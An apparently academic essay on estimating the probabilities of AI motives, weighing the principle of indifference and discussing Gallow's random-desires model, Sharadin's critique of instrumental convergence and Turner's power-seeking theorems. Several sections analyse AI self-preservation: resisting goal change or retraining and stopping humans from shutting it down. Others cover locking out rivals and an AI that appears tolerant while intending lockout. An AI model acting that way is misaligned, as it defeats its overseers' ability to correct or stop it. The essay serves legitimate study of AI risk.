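Jaynes conceded that the wine-and-water puzzle leaves too many things unspecified for any solution to respect them all. Requiring the method to stay the same when the words "wine" and "water" are exchanged rules out 5/8 and 15/16 as probabilities that the mixture contains at most twice as much wine as water, since each comes from treating the two liquids differently. But 5/6 remains possible, as does the answer of about 0.82 that comes from spreading credence evenly over the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water.

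Jaynes's method gives every case in a finite list the same probability if shuffling their names leaves the problem exactly as it was. So lockout, openness and merger would get one third each if the whole problem were "an AI has one of three motives". But Jaynes also requires the statement of a problem to include every circumstance that, by common sense, may influence the result. A forecaster who knows that lockout takes a lot of resources, or is useful, has to include that, and then the names are no longer interchangeable.

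### Starting from what explains the rest

Suppose a man drew one marble from a bag that could contain only red, blue and green ones. He then left a lamp on if the marble was red, and off otherwise. Counting the lamp's two possible states suggests a probability of 1/2 that it is on, while counting the marble's three possible colours suggests 1/3. Huemer thinks 1/3 is plainly right, because the marble's colour explains the lamp's state and not the other way round.

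His rule is to spread credence evenly over the possibilities at the most basic level of explanation. Causes are more basic than their effects, and parts are more basic than the whole. Suppose a newly made artificial brain is in one of four million physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. Because the physical state determines the feeling, the rule spreads credence evenly over the physical states, which makes the probability of pain 2.5%. Spreading it evenly over pain, pleasure and neutrality would give one third.

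The rule also makes learning possible. Take a process that produces A or B each time, with some unknown but fixed chance of A. The chance explains the results, so we spread our credence evenly over its possible values from 0 to 1. After *i* results in a row that are all A, the probability that the next is A comes to (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2). After 98 in a row it is 99%, whereas a person who spread his credence evenly over the possible sequences would still say 50%. (Huemer's solution requires that laws and chances really do explain events. On the view that a law of nature is only a summary of what happens, the individual events are more basic, and his rule leads back to 50%.)

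Lockout, openness and merger resemble the lamp. How an AI treats others depends on its final goals, abilities and situation, so Huemer's rule blocks the direct argument for giving each outcome a probability of 1/3. If we apply the rule to the twelve equally probable final goals from earlier, nine of which lead to lockout, the probability of lockout is 3/4. But final goals also have causes. Suppose there are four ways to train the AI, and only one can produce any of those nine goals. Training is more basic than the goals it produces, so we should give each way of training a probability of 1/4, and the probability of lockout falls to at most 1/4.

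Huemer recognises that we often don't know what the most basic level is. Chemists once had good reason to start from atoms, and then physicists discovered that atoms have parts. His suggestion is to use the most basic level we know of, and to revise our credences when we find a deeper one. With AI this would make the forecast unstable, because there is always something further back, such as the companies' reasons for choosing one way of training over another. The rule also leaves the division within each level open. Someone who counted two variants of one training method separately would have five methods, and lockout would get 1/5 or 2/5. (The debate over whether AIs will scheme against their developers has its own uses for Huemer's rule.)

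### Evidence that only looks balanced

Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2009) defends indifference by attributing the paradoxes to mistaken judgments about which possibilities the evidence supports equally. If the evidence supported lockout and "anything else" equally, and also supported lockout, openness and merger equally, it would support openness exactly as much as "openness or merger". That can't be right if merger is a serious possibility.

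That argument doesn't rely on probability or the principle of indifference. The two judgements about the evidence conflict on their own, so at least one is false, and we can keep the principle. Greaves finds White's argument persuasive, though she thinks the difficulty remains in another form. A forecaster who accepts White's view has to find out which possibilities the evidence really supports equally before assigning them equal probabilities.

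Evidence can fail to favour either of two possibilities because it supports both equally or because the considerations are too different to compare. Adding a small reason on one side can help distinguish these cases. If two sealed boxes seem equally likely to contain a prize, and a usually reliable friend says she heard something rattle in the left one, the left one becomes more likely. Now suppose a forecaster who can't say whether lockout is more probable than openness learns that one more company trains its AI on competitive games, which is a slight reason to expect lockout. If the evidence had been exactly balanced before, he should now consider lockout more probable. Most people in his position would still say they can't tell, which suggests that they never thought the evidence was equal.

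### Limiting the worst error

In *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, Richard Pettigrew argues for equal credences from the idea that credences should be accurate, without relying on a comparison of evidence. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for something true, or to 0 for something false. A standard measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between the credences and these ideal values.

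If someone assigns a credence of one third to each motive, the inaccuracy is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or about 0.67, whichever motive the AI has. If they instead assign 1/2 to lockout and 1/4 to each of the others, the inaccuracy is 0.375 if the AI wants lockout but 0.875 if it wants openness. Any unequal credences have a worst case above 0.67. The inaccuracy equals 1 − 2*c* plus the sum of the squares of all three credences, where *c* is the credence in the true motive. That sum is smallest when the credences are equal, and unequal credences always leave some motive with less than one third, so the inaccuracy is above 0.67 if that motive is the true one. A person without evidence who wants to minimize the largest possible inaccuracy should therefore choose equal credences.

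But it is unclear why only the worst case should matter. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) discusses how much depends on this decision rule, called Maximin. Many people accept a small risk of a bad result for a good chance of a better one, and they could do the same with their beliefs. The result also still depends on the choice of partition.

Another objection, from Myrvold's *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017), is that Pettigrew's equal credences prevent people from learning from experience, as with the ravens. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2022) permits equal credences of this kind but no longer requires them. On this later view, a forecaster may start with one third for each motive but can't call others irrational for starting with different probabilities.

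### Declining to give a number

Norton thinks the principle of indifference is correct and the mistake is to express ignorance as a probability. If we are completely ignorant about a claim, we should believe it as much as its negation. So we should believe in lockout as much as in "openness or merger", and in openness as much as in "lockout or merger".

A claim can't be more credible than a weaker claim that follows from it, so lockout is no more credible than "lockout or merger". That is the negation of openness and is as credible as openness, so lockout is no more credible than openness. By the same reasoning, openness is no more credible than lockout. All these claims therefore get the same degree of belief, which Norton calls *I*, for ignorance. This degree of belief can't be a probability, because if lockout, openness and merger each had the same probability as its negation, each would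 have probability 1/2, and the total would be 3/2.

This dissolves the paradoxes, because dividing up the cases differently no longer changes the degrees of belief. But Norton's state of ignorance is hard to act on. Anyone sensible would prefer a ticket that pays a dollar if the AI wants openness or merger to one that pays a dollar only if it wants openness, yet Norton's degrees of belief are the same for both. His account also describes complete ignorance, whereas forecasters know something about AI. He allows equal probabilities when people know enough to identify the right partition, so the argument for one third has to show that forecasters know that much.

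A less drastic option is an *imprecise credence*, a belief represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single number. A forecaster might consider every probability of lockout from 10% to 60% compatible with his evidence and decline to choose among them. This seems more honest than assigning one third, although he still has to explain why the range stops at 60% rather than 65%.

It can also make decisions harder. Suppose a safeguard costs 30 million dollars and would prevent a loss of 100 million if the AI aims at lockout. The forecaster's set of probabilities for that aim includes both 10% and 60%. At 10%, the safeguard saves 10 million on average, which is less than it costs, but at 60% it saves 60 million, which is more. Greaves sets out three rules for such situations. Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better according to every probability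 in the set, so the forecaster may either buy the safeguard or decline it. Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better according to any probability in the set, so neither choice is permissible, even though he has to make one. Under a third rule, there is no definite answer about which options are permissible.

Imprecise credences also spread, as White's paper illustrates with a coin. Someone who knows the AI's motive covers the heads and tails markings on a fair coin, then writes "lockout" on one side and "not lockout" on the other, with the true label on the heads side. Before the toss, the forecaster's credence in heads is exactly 1/2. The coin lands with "lockout" facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the AI wants lockout.

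If the probability of lockout is *p*, the chance of this result was *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2, or 1/2. The chance of getting this result with the coin landing heads was *p*/2, so the probability of heads is now *p*. Since *p* can be anything from 10% to 60%, the forecaster's credence in heads has spread from 50% to that whole range. This is called *dilation*. If "not lockout" had come up, his credence would have spread to between 40% and 90%. He knew before the toss that his credence would spread to one of these two ranges.

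Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this is untenable if we accept Bas van Fraassen's principle that people's present credences should match the ones they expect to have later. He thinks defenders of imprecise credence must either find a compelling reason to reject that principle or accept precise credences in White's case. They could reply that dilation is appropriate here because the writing on the coin ties heads to a question the forecaster can't answer, so he can no longer treat the toss as ordinary. Even so, it is awkward for a method to let a person look at a coin and predictably end up with a vaguer opinion about it.

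### Two kinds of cluelessness

Whether a forecaster needs imprecise credences depends on why he can't decide. Suppose you help an old woman across the road. This slightly delays several people, which changes which children they conceive, and one of those children might have a descendant who becomes a dictator in the twenty-second century. But every such story about the harm from helping has an exact counterpart about the harm from not helping. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*, and she thinks we should give the two stories equal credence.

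In *complex cluelessness*, there are real reasons to expect each option to have the better consequences, but the reasons are of different kinds and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably also affects the size of the population. Some people argue that the world has too many people, and others that it has too few. The two sets of arguments don't mirror each other, so we can't cancel them out. Greaves denies that any plausible principle would require equal credence in a claim and its negation just because the arguments are inconclusive.

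AI motives look like the second kind. An AI that shuts out its rivals would face fewer threats and could use more resources, while one that leaves them free avoids a possible war and can benefit from whatever they produce or discover. The size of the threat depends on how fast a rival could catch up, and the value of others' discoveries depends on how much the AI could discover alone. The reasons for openness are all different from the reasons for lockout, so swapping the names of the two options would not turn one case into the other.

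Some narrower questions about AI do involve simple cluelessness. Suppose a company trains two systems, A and B, with the same data and methods, differing only in the random numbers used to start the training. Testers find that exactly one wants lockout, but lose the record of which. Any reason to suspect A is equally a reason to suspect B, so each should get a probability of 1/2 of being the one that wants lockout.

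### Exchanging the labels

The case of A and B suggests a practical test, which is to write down everything we know that bears on the question, swap the two labels wherever they occur, and check whether the description is still true. This is a version of Norton's condition for symmetric descriptions, which must describe the same possibilities and turn into each other when we switch the terms. In the company's records, A and B had the same data and the same training, and one of them wants lockout. Swapping the labels leaves these records unchanged.

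Almost nothing would pass this test if we applied it very strictly. A coin may have a portrait on heads and a coat of arms on tails, so swapping the words "heads" and "tails" would make a true description of it false. We ignore this difference because the pictures don't noticeably affect how the coin lands. The test therefore requires some judgement about which differences matter, but it's usually easier to judge whether a particular difference matters than whether a whole body of evidence is balanced.

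Here is the result for lockout and openness:

| What we know | After exchanging the labels |
|---|---|
| To maintain lockout, an AI must keep finding rivals and stopping them. | To maintain openness, an AI must keep finding rivals and stopping them. This is false. |
| An AI can achieve lockout only if it can overpower or outmanoeuvre everyone else. | An AI can achieve openness only if it can overpower or outmanoeuvre everyone else. This is false, since a weak AI can leave others free. |
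| Lockout would protect an AI's plans from competitors, whatever its final goal. | Openness would protect an AI's plans from competitors. This is false, since the competitors would still be there. |
| Under openness, an AI could benefit from strong and independent partners. | Under lockout, an AI could benefit from strong and independent partners. This is false, since it would have prevented them from becoming strong. |

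These differences matter because an agent's reasons for wanting something usually include what it must give up to get it, whether it is feasible and what it is good for. Merger fails the test against either lockout or openness, because it takes at least two parties and usually some way to make each keep to the agreement, whereas an AI can aim at lockout or openness on its own.

The failed test doesn't show which motive is more probable. Lockout's drawbacks and the strength it requires are reasons to lower its probability, and its usefulness for many different goals is a reason to raise it. A forecaster who weighs these could still assign lockout a probability of one third, but he would be basing that number on estimates of drawbacks and benefits, and should change it if those estimates change.

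## Drawing an AI's desires at random

A forecaster could still treat an AI's final desires symmetrically, as in the earlier example with twelve equally probable final goals, even though lockout, openness and merger fail the label test. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow extends this approach to all possible desires in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) to test whether Bostrom's convergence thesis gives a reason to expect catastrophe.

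Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. For the sake of argument, he grants Bostrom's assumptions that Sia has desires and that, unless someone designs them carefully, we should think of them as a random sample from all possible desires. He finds both assumptions questionable, because a program might manage your finances without wanting anything, and training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task.

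Gallow also distinguishes the claim that resources, technology and so on would be useful to Sia from the claim that it would be rational for Sia to pursue them. Only the second claim predicts behaviour. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Some people answer that pursuing resources and technology would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks for Sia are minor is already assuming something about its desires.

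### How the model works

1. List every way the whole history of the world might go, as far as Sia knows. Gallow calls these *worlds* and assumes that there are finitely many.
2. Represent Sia's desires by a number for each world. The better a world satisfies Sia, the higher its number.
3. For each act open to Sia, multiply each world's number by the probability that the act would lead to that world, and add up the results. The total is the act's *expected utility*, and Sia chooses the act with the highest one.
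4. Treat the numbers as random, because nobody knows them. Each has the same average, and is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it. Learning some of the numbers tells us nothing about the others.
5. Ask whether the probability that Sia chooses a particular act from a menu of *n* acts is greater than 1/*n*.

Gallow draws only Sia's desires at random. He specifies the available options and their consequences separately, because he knows of no natural way to spread probability over all the decisions Sia could face. Some of his results hold for every decision, and others depend on the details of the decision.

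He also lets Sia care about what it does as well as the results. If Sia mostly wants to calculate pi, it may dislike interrupting the calculation to take over the world, even if a takeover would help it calculate more later. The description of each world therefore includes what Sia did, so no two acts can lead to the same world. Any act could then be the best one for some desires. If Sia cared only about results, and could bring about each result for certain, an act with uncertain results could never be better than all the others.

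### Results for a single choice

Given any two acts, random desires are equally likely to make Sia prefer either one. This is because any set of desires can be inverted, so that worlds valued above average are valued equally far below it, and vice versa. The inverted desires are just as probable as the originals and reverse Sia's preference between the two acts. If lockout and openness were the only options, Sia would therefore choose each with probability 1/2, however different their consequences.

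With three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, even though either act in any pair is equally likely to be the better one. If the numbers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread for every world, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to one world for certain, and a third leads to either of two further worlds with equal probability. The third act's expected utility is the average of two random numbers, and averages tend to be less extreme than single numbers, so the third act is less likely to be either the best or the worst of the three. Sia chooses it with a probability of about 30%, compared with 35% for each of the others.

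In general, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This square root is 1 for an act whose result is certain and about 0.71 for the coin toss. In Gallow's example, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

The lean also has a limit. Gallow proves that each of *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1) of being the best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. Suppose one of three acts leaves so much to chance that its expected utility is always about average. It is still the best if both of the others turn out below average, which has a probability of 25%.

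### Results for a series of choices

Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next, but it must take the last one if it gets that far. If each prize is equally likely to be the one Sia wants most, it takes the first with probability 1/5 and waits with probability 4/5. Gallow finds this tendency to keep more choices open both in agents that pick a complete plan and stick to it and in agents that decide afresh each day, predicting what they will choose later.

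He finds a similar bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes, A and B, tomorrow. Today it can keep its desires or replace them with new ones that would certainly make it choose A. If it keeps them, it will get whichever prize it prefers. So it should change them only if getting A with changed desires is better, by its present standards, than getting either prize with its old ones. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, the probability that changing is better is 1/3, so Sia keeps its desires with a probability of 2/3.

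Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because Sia can't know what it would choose afterwards. Keeping choices open can also conflict with staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia picks a complete plan at random, it will probably play.

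### From a lean to a catastrophe

The lean against chance may not make Sia more likely to eliminate humans. A world without them might be more predictable, but Gallow points out that the attempt could leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how people responded. A future without humans might also offer Sia fewer choices, since agents tend to force decisions on one another. Although humans may threaten Sia's desires, they may also help satisfy them.

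Catastrophe could be improbable even if all the leans pointed towards it. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either. Gallow concludes that the leans support Bostrom's prediction weakly at best, and that we need to find out what future AI systems are likely to want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* similarly concludes that the leading defences of the convergence thesis are too weak to support the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

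### Ten plans

Jeremy Gillen raised the main objection when Gallow posted a draft online. When Gallow applies his result about pairs to a series of choices, he compares complete plans, but instrumental convergence is about what many plans have in common, especially at the start.

Suppose an AI has ten complete plans, and its unknown desires are equally likely to make any of them the best. In any pair of plans, each is also equally likely to be the better one. Nine of the plans begin by gathering resources and then diverge, while the tenth skips that step. The probability that the best plan begins by gathering resources is 9/10. So symmetry between complete plans is compatible with one first step being much more likely than another.

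Gillen gives an example of two plans, each with a million steps. One makes a million small changes to the world, and the other improves the AI's technology first and then makes 999,999 larger changes. An AI with randomly drawn desires is equally likely to prefer either plan, but nearly all of the best plans might still begin by improving technology.

In his reply, Gallow agreed that Sia is biased towards early steps that open up more plans. But plans for gaining power also tend to leave more to chance, which makes Sia less likely to choose them. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in Gillen's example.

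The bias against plans that leave more to chance can matter a lot. Suppose seven of the ten plans begin with gathering resources and leave so much to chance that their expected utility is always about average, while the other three have certain results. A gathering plan is then best only if all three others turn out below average, which has probability 1/8. If all ten plans had certain results, the probability that a gathering plan is best would be 7/10. But if nine of the ten plans began with gathering resources, the bias could never bring that probability below 1/2, because the remaining plan would have to be better than all nine, and it has only an even chance of being better than any given one.

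Gillen then suggested removing both biases by making every result predictable and giving the AI the same number of possible actions whether or not it improves its technology. The improvement's only effect is to make each action ten times as powerful. He still expected most random desires to favour improving first, though he acknowledged that this depends somewhat on how one spreads probability over the desires.

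Gallow assumes that the values an AI assigns to different outcomes are independent, and his conclusion depends on this more than he suggests. Suppose an AI could bring about ten nearly identical outcomes with its present tools, or ten that are very different from one another with better tools. If all twenty values are independent, the best outcome is equally likely to be in either group, so the AI has a probability of 1/2 of wanting better tools. But an agent that cares about paperclips would value two nearly identical outcomes almost equally. If the ten similar outcomes all have the same value, the AI has only one chance of a very good result with its present tools and ten with better ones. The probability of wanting better tools then rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

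Gallow defends his way of spreading probability as the most natural he could find and asks critics to propose a better one. An obvious candidate is to assume that an AI values similar worlds similarly, but that requires deciding which worlds are similar, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't help with that.

Gillen's question is the one that bears on AI motives. Lockout covers thousands of ways an AI could exclude others, and a forecaster wants their total probability. Knowing that each one is as likely as any particular plan for openness doesn't help much. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* has a definition of convergence that suits this question. It defines convergence by which branch an agent with random preferences would probably take at a fork in a decision tree, whatever the agent does after that.

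But the answer of 9/10 depends on how we count plans. If the direct plan comes in nine versions that differ in the order of the work, and we count each version separately, there are eighteen plans and the probability falls to 1/2. So the problem of choosing a partition returns in the list of plans, even though the desires were what we wanted to treat symmetrically. (Some theorems about power-seeking avoid assuming any particular distribution over desires, though they need other kinds of symmetry.)

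### More useful than what?

Gallow accepts the premise of random desires and asks what an agent with such desires would do. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) challenges an earlier step that Bostrom's argument depends on, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin asks what "promote" means in this claim.

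An act seems to promote a goal if it makes success more likely than some alternative would, so we need to specify the alternative. Comparing the act with not doing it can give the wrong result. Suppose Artie will get a job if he emails either the head of the department or the dean, and that he would email the dean if he didn't email the head. Emailing the head guarantees him the job, but it doesn't raise his chances, because he would have got the job anyway. Sharadin instead compares acts with specific alternatives. Emailing the head promotes Artie's goal compared with emailing the college president, who would turn him down, but not compared with emailing the dean.

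This changes what Bostrom's argument can show. Acquiring extreme resources serves almost any goal better than acquiring none, but an AI will rarely have to choose between these two. Similarly, a man is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison, but this is alarming only if those are his only options. It would be frightening if extreme resources served almost any goal better than moderate ones, but Sharadin thinks this is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would do worse with the million.

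He also considers a different account, in which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. Each grain of sand that an AI counts brings the world closer to one in which it has counted them all. Owning more resources doesn't, unless the goal mentions resources. More resources might make the AI more likely to finish counting, but that again raises the question of what to compare having them with.

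One reply is that Bostrom's examples, such as calculating the digits of pi, are open-ended, so an AI could always use more resources. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He adds that even for an open-ended goal, pursuing extreme resources may be worse than pursuing moderate ones, even if having them would be better, because the attempt is harder and can fail disastrously.

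To see how much this matters, suppose an AI has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it leaves others free. If it tries to lock them out and succeeds, its chance rises to 99%, but if it tries and fails, its chance drops to 10%. Trying is worthwhile only if its probability of success is at least 90%:

0.99*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) > 0.90, so *p* > 0.80/0.89 ≈ 0.90

Many systems would fall short of that, but a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else might not. So Sharadin's second answer depends on how powerful the AI is compared with its rivals, and the answer is weakest in the situation that worries Bostrom.

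The gum example is also open to question. An AI that wanted to be certain it had bought the gum could use extra resources to keep checking, as Bostrom's AI does with its 32 paperclips. If it had no other goals and acquiring the resources had no downside, even a tiny increase in the probability that it had succeeded would be a reason to acquire them. Sharadin could reply that acquiring them takes time and involves risks, and that this AI wanted its gum immediately.

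Sharadin and Gallow also describe different kinds of agent. A person who wants only a stick of gum is indifferent between all the worlds in which he gets it. In Gallow's model, the probability that random desires rank any two worlds exactly equal is zero, so Sia almost certainly has some preference about everything else in the universe. Sharadin fairly cites Gallow in support of his view that random sampling doesn't make extreme resources generally useful, but "most possible goals" means something different for agents like Sia than for agents like the gum buyer.

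Sharadin's challenge succeeds against a quick inference from "almost any goal is possible" to "almost any AI will want to lock others out". For an AI to want lockout, lockout must be better than the best alternative available to it, not just better than doing nothing. We can't infer from the orthogonality thesis how often that is true.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires keeping one's desires. They distinguish taking suitable means to one's ends from having good reasons for those ends. Instrumental convergence concerns only the first, and they argue that when an agent drops a goal, it doesn't by doing so fail to take a means required for any goal it has.

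In one of Southan and colleagues' examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. According to Southan and colleagues, she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time.

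The obvious reply is that Marian made her mistake on the first day. She still wanted the wall to be blue, she knew it wouldn't be unless she pressed the button, and she chose not to press it. Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to make sure you will later lack the means you need, as Marian would have done if she had thrown away her paint that day. They make an exception when you will lack the goal itself, because Marian no longer wants a blue wall by the time it goes unpainted, so she hasn't failed by her own standards. Critics answer that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means to a goal you have, rather than in failing to achieve it, and that Marian neglected those means while she still had the goal.

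The critics are right about one important kind of agent, a system devoted to maximising a quantity. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the standard argument that such a system, if it can foresee the effects of its actions, will never choose to stop maximising that quantity. Suppose an AI can make ten paperclips a day for two days, but could change its goal to baking cakes after the first day. If it wants as many paperclips as possible over both days, keeping its goal gives it twenty and changing it gives it ten. If it only wants to succeed each day at whatever its goal is that day, paperclips and cakes are equally good, and it would do best to adopt a trivially easy goal.

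Sia belongs to the first kind, because its present desires rank whole histories, including what happens after those desires change. So the timing argument doesn't change the probability of 2/3 in Gallow's example. It matters for AI systems whose goals work more loosely, like the many goals that people would give up without much regret. In the forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan also accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that a superintelligence might keep its goals for other reasons. The paper claims only that an AI would not be irrational to give up a goal, and that could be true even if nearly every AI kept its goals.

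If an AI didn't mind losing its goals, it would have one less reason to shut people out, because it wouldn't need to stop them from retraining it. It could still want their resources, or want to stop them from interfering with what it was doing at the moment.

### The three scenarios under random desires

Suppose Sia faces a single choice of whether to aim for lockout, openness or merger. Gallow's lower bound gives each a probability of at least 1/4, so none can have more than 1/2. Each gets 1/3 if all three leave the same amount to chance, but it isn't clear which leaves the least. Lockout depends on how others resist, openness on what they do with their freedom, and merger on what the partners agree to. Splitting lockout into three acts, according to whom the AI excludes, would again raise its probability to 3/5 if all five acts left the same amount to chance and their values were independent.

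The tendency to keep one's desires makes merging less likely, because a jointly governed system will usually not want exactly what either partner wanted. In the two-prize example, suppose the option of changing Sia's desires is replaced by the option of merging into a joint system that will certainly choose A. By the same reasoning, the probability that Sia stays separate is 2/3. Better prizes from a partner could easily outweigh this tendency.

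The lean towards keeping choices open probably favours openness at first, since an AI that leaves others free today may be able to exclude them or combine with them later, while a completed lockout or merger may be hard to undo. Suppose Sia has five plans, each equally likely to be the best:

| Plan | First step | Final aim |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude others now | Lockout | Lockout |
| Combine with others now | Merger | Merger |
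| Leave others free for good | Openness | Openness |
| Leave others free, then exclude them | Openness | Lockout |
| Leave others free, then combine with them | Openness | Merger |

The probability that Sia starts with openness is 3/5, but the probability that it intends to leave others free for good is only 1/5. Someone who saw it behave tolerantly and concluded that it intended to stay tolerant would be wrong two times out of three.

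Now suppose that rivals catch up quickly, so that Sia can't exclude them later. The fourth plan is then unavailable, and the probability that Sia aims at lockout falls from 2/5 to 1/4, although its desires are still drawn at random.

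## Theorems that swap rewards between outcomes

Gallow's results depend on how one spreads probability over an AI's desires. One can instead start with any set of desires, swap the values it assigns to different outcomes, and count how often each action is best. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used such swaps in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to prove a version of instrumental convergence.

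Their model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems, called agents, learn from numerical rewards. The agent is always in one of a finite number of *states*, such as the positions in a board game. It chooses an *action*, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly at random. A *reward function* gives each state a number, its reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and a policy is *optimal* if no other would collect more reward over time. The *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now. When the rate is close to 1, the rewards where the agent ends up almost entirely determine which policy is optimal.

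### Eighteen orders out of twenty-four

Suppose a very patient robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a cupboard and switches off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a corridor that leads to a kitchen, a library and a garden, and it will stay forever in whichever of the three it enters.

Now suppose the cupboard, the kitchen, the library and the garden have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and the robot always goes wherever the 4 is. If the 4 is in the cupboard, the other three rewards can go in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and the same is true for each of the other places. So the robot goes left in 6 orders and right in 18.

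The sizes of the rewards make no difference, so the result would be the same with 1, 2, 3 and 1,000. It would also hold if we started from a reward function that someone wrote to make the robot switch itself off. That function is one of the 24 rearrangements, and 18 of the 24 still send the robot right.

This is because, in any order that puts the 4 in the cupboard, exchanging the cupboard's reward with the kitchen's makes the robot go right. Doing this to all six such orders gives six different orders with the 4 in the kitchen. Exchanging the cupboard's reward with the library's or the garden's instead gives twelve more, with the 4 in the library or the garden.

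### The general theorem

The robot's case works because the right-hand side contains a copy of what is on the left, namely a place to stay for ever. Turner and colleagues generalise this. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of long-run possibilities, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle of states, and one set contains a copy of the other once we swap the names of some states. Then for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with the larger set as favour the other action.

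This version applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. A similar theorem covers less patient agents, but it requires the larger set to contain a copy of the whole paths, and few environments are that regular. Both versions assume that the agent can see exactly which state it is in and that its policy is optimal. Chance can also prevent the larger set from containing the required copy. If the corridor floor sometimes collapsed under the robot, no place on the right would offer the same certainty as the cupboard, and the theorem might not apply.

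Shutdown is the most important application. A model usually represents shutdown as a single final state because an agent that is off can't reach any other state, while an agent that stays on can still reach many. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost ends the game, and avoiding it keeps thousands of other endings available. Turner and colleagues conclude that patient, optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

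Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in an unusual sense, which they compare to a vote where every rearrangement of a reward function has one vote. The theorem holds for each reward function separately, so it needs no assumption about how likely different reward functions are. But to get from 18 votes out of 24 to a probability of 3/4, a forecaster has to assume that all the rearrangements are equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others.

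### Power as average success

The theorem in the previous example is about optimal actions. To connect it with power, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *γ* is the discount rate and *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state *s*, with later rewards discounted. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as the agent gives later rewards more weight.

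For the robot, suppose each reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the cupboard the robot has no choice, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. In the corridor it can choose the best of three, and the highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average. Going right therefore leads to more power. (The robot then gives this power up again, since it has to leave the corridor to get to the kitchen.)

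The amount of power depends on which reward functions we average over. If only the cupboard ever had a reward, the cupboard would have the most power.

An action that leads to less power can also be more likely to be optimal. In an example from an appendix, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3. Turner's explanation of the theorem on LessWrong, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives a more familiar example. If you had to travel to a random spot on Earth as fast as possible, you would probably start by driving to the nearest airport. But if you owned a jet that could fly you straight from home to that spot, going to the airport would slow you down. So whether most goals favour a particular kind of power depends on what the agent can already do.

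### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents don't find optimal policies for difficult tasks. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with *retargetability*. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing one of its inputs, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

Suppose that whenever an input makes the agent prefer set A, *n* ways of rearranging that input make the agent prefer set B instead, and that they never produce the same rearranged input twice. Then at least *n* times as many rearrangements favour B as favour A. For the robot, *n* is 3, with 18 orders favouring B and 6 favouring A.

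The theorem doesn't require a clever agent. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the agent takes a number from 1 to 6, dies if the number is 1, and otherwise survives. Since five of the six numbers lead to survival, the agent is retargetable from death to survival. The theorem would not apply to an agent that chose death whatever the number, because that agent would not be retargetable.

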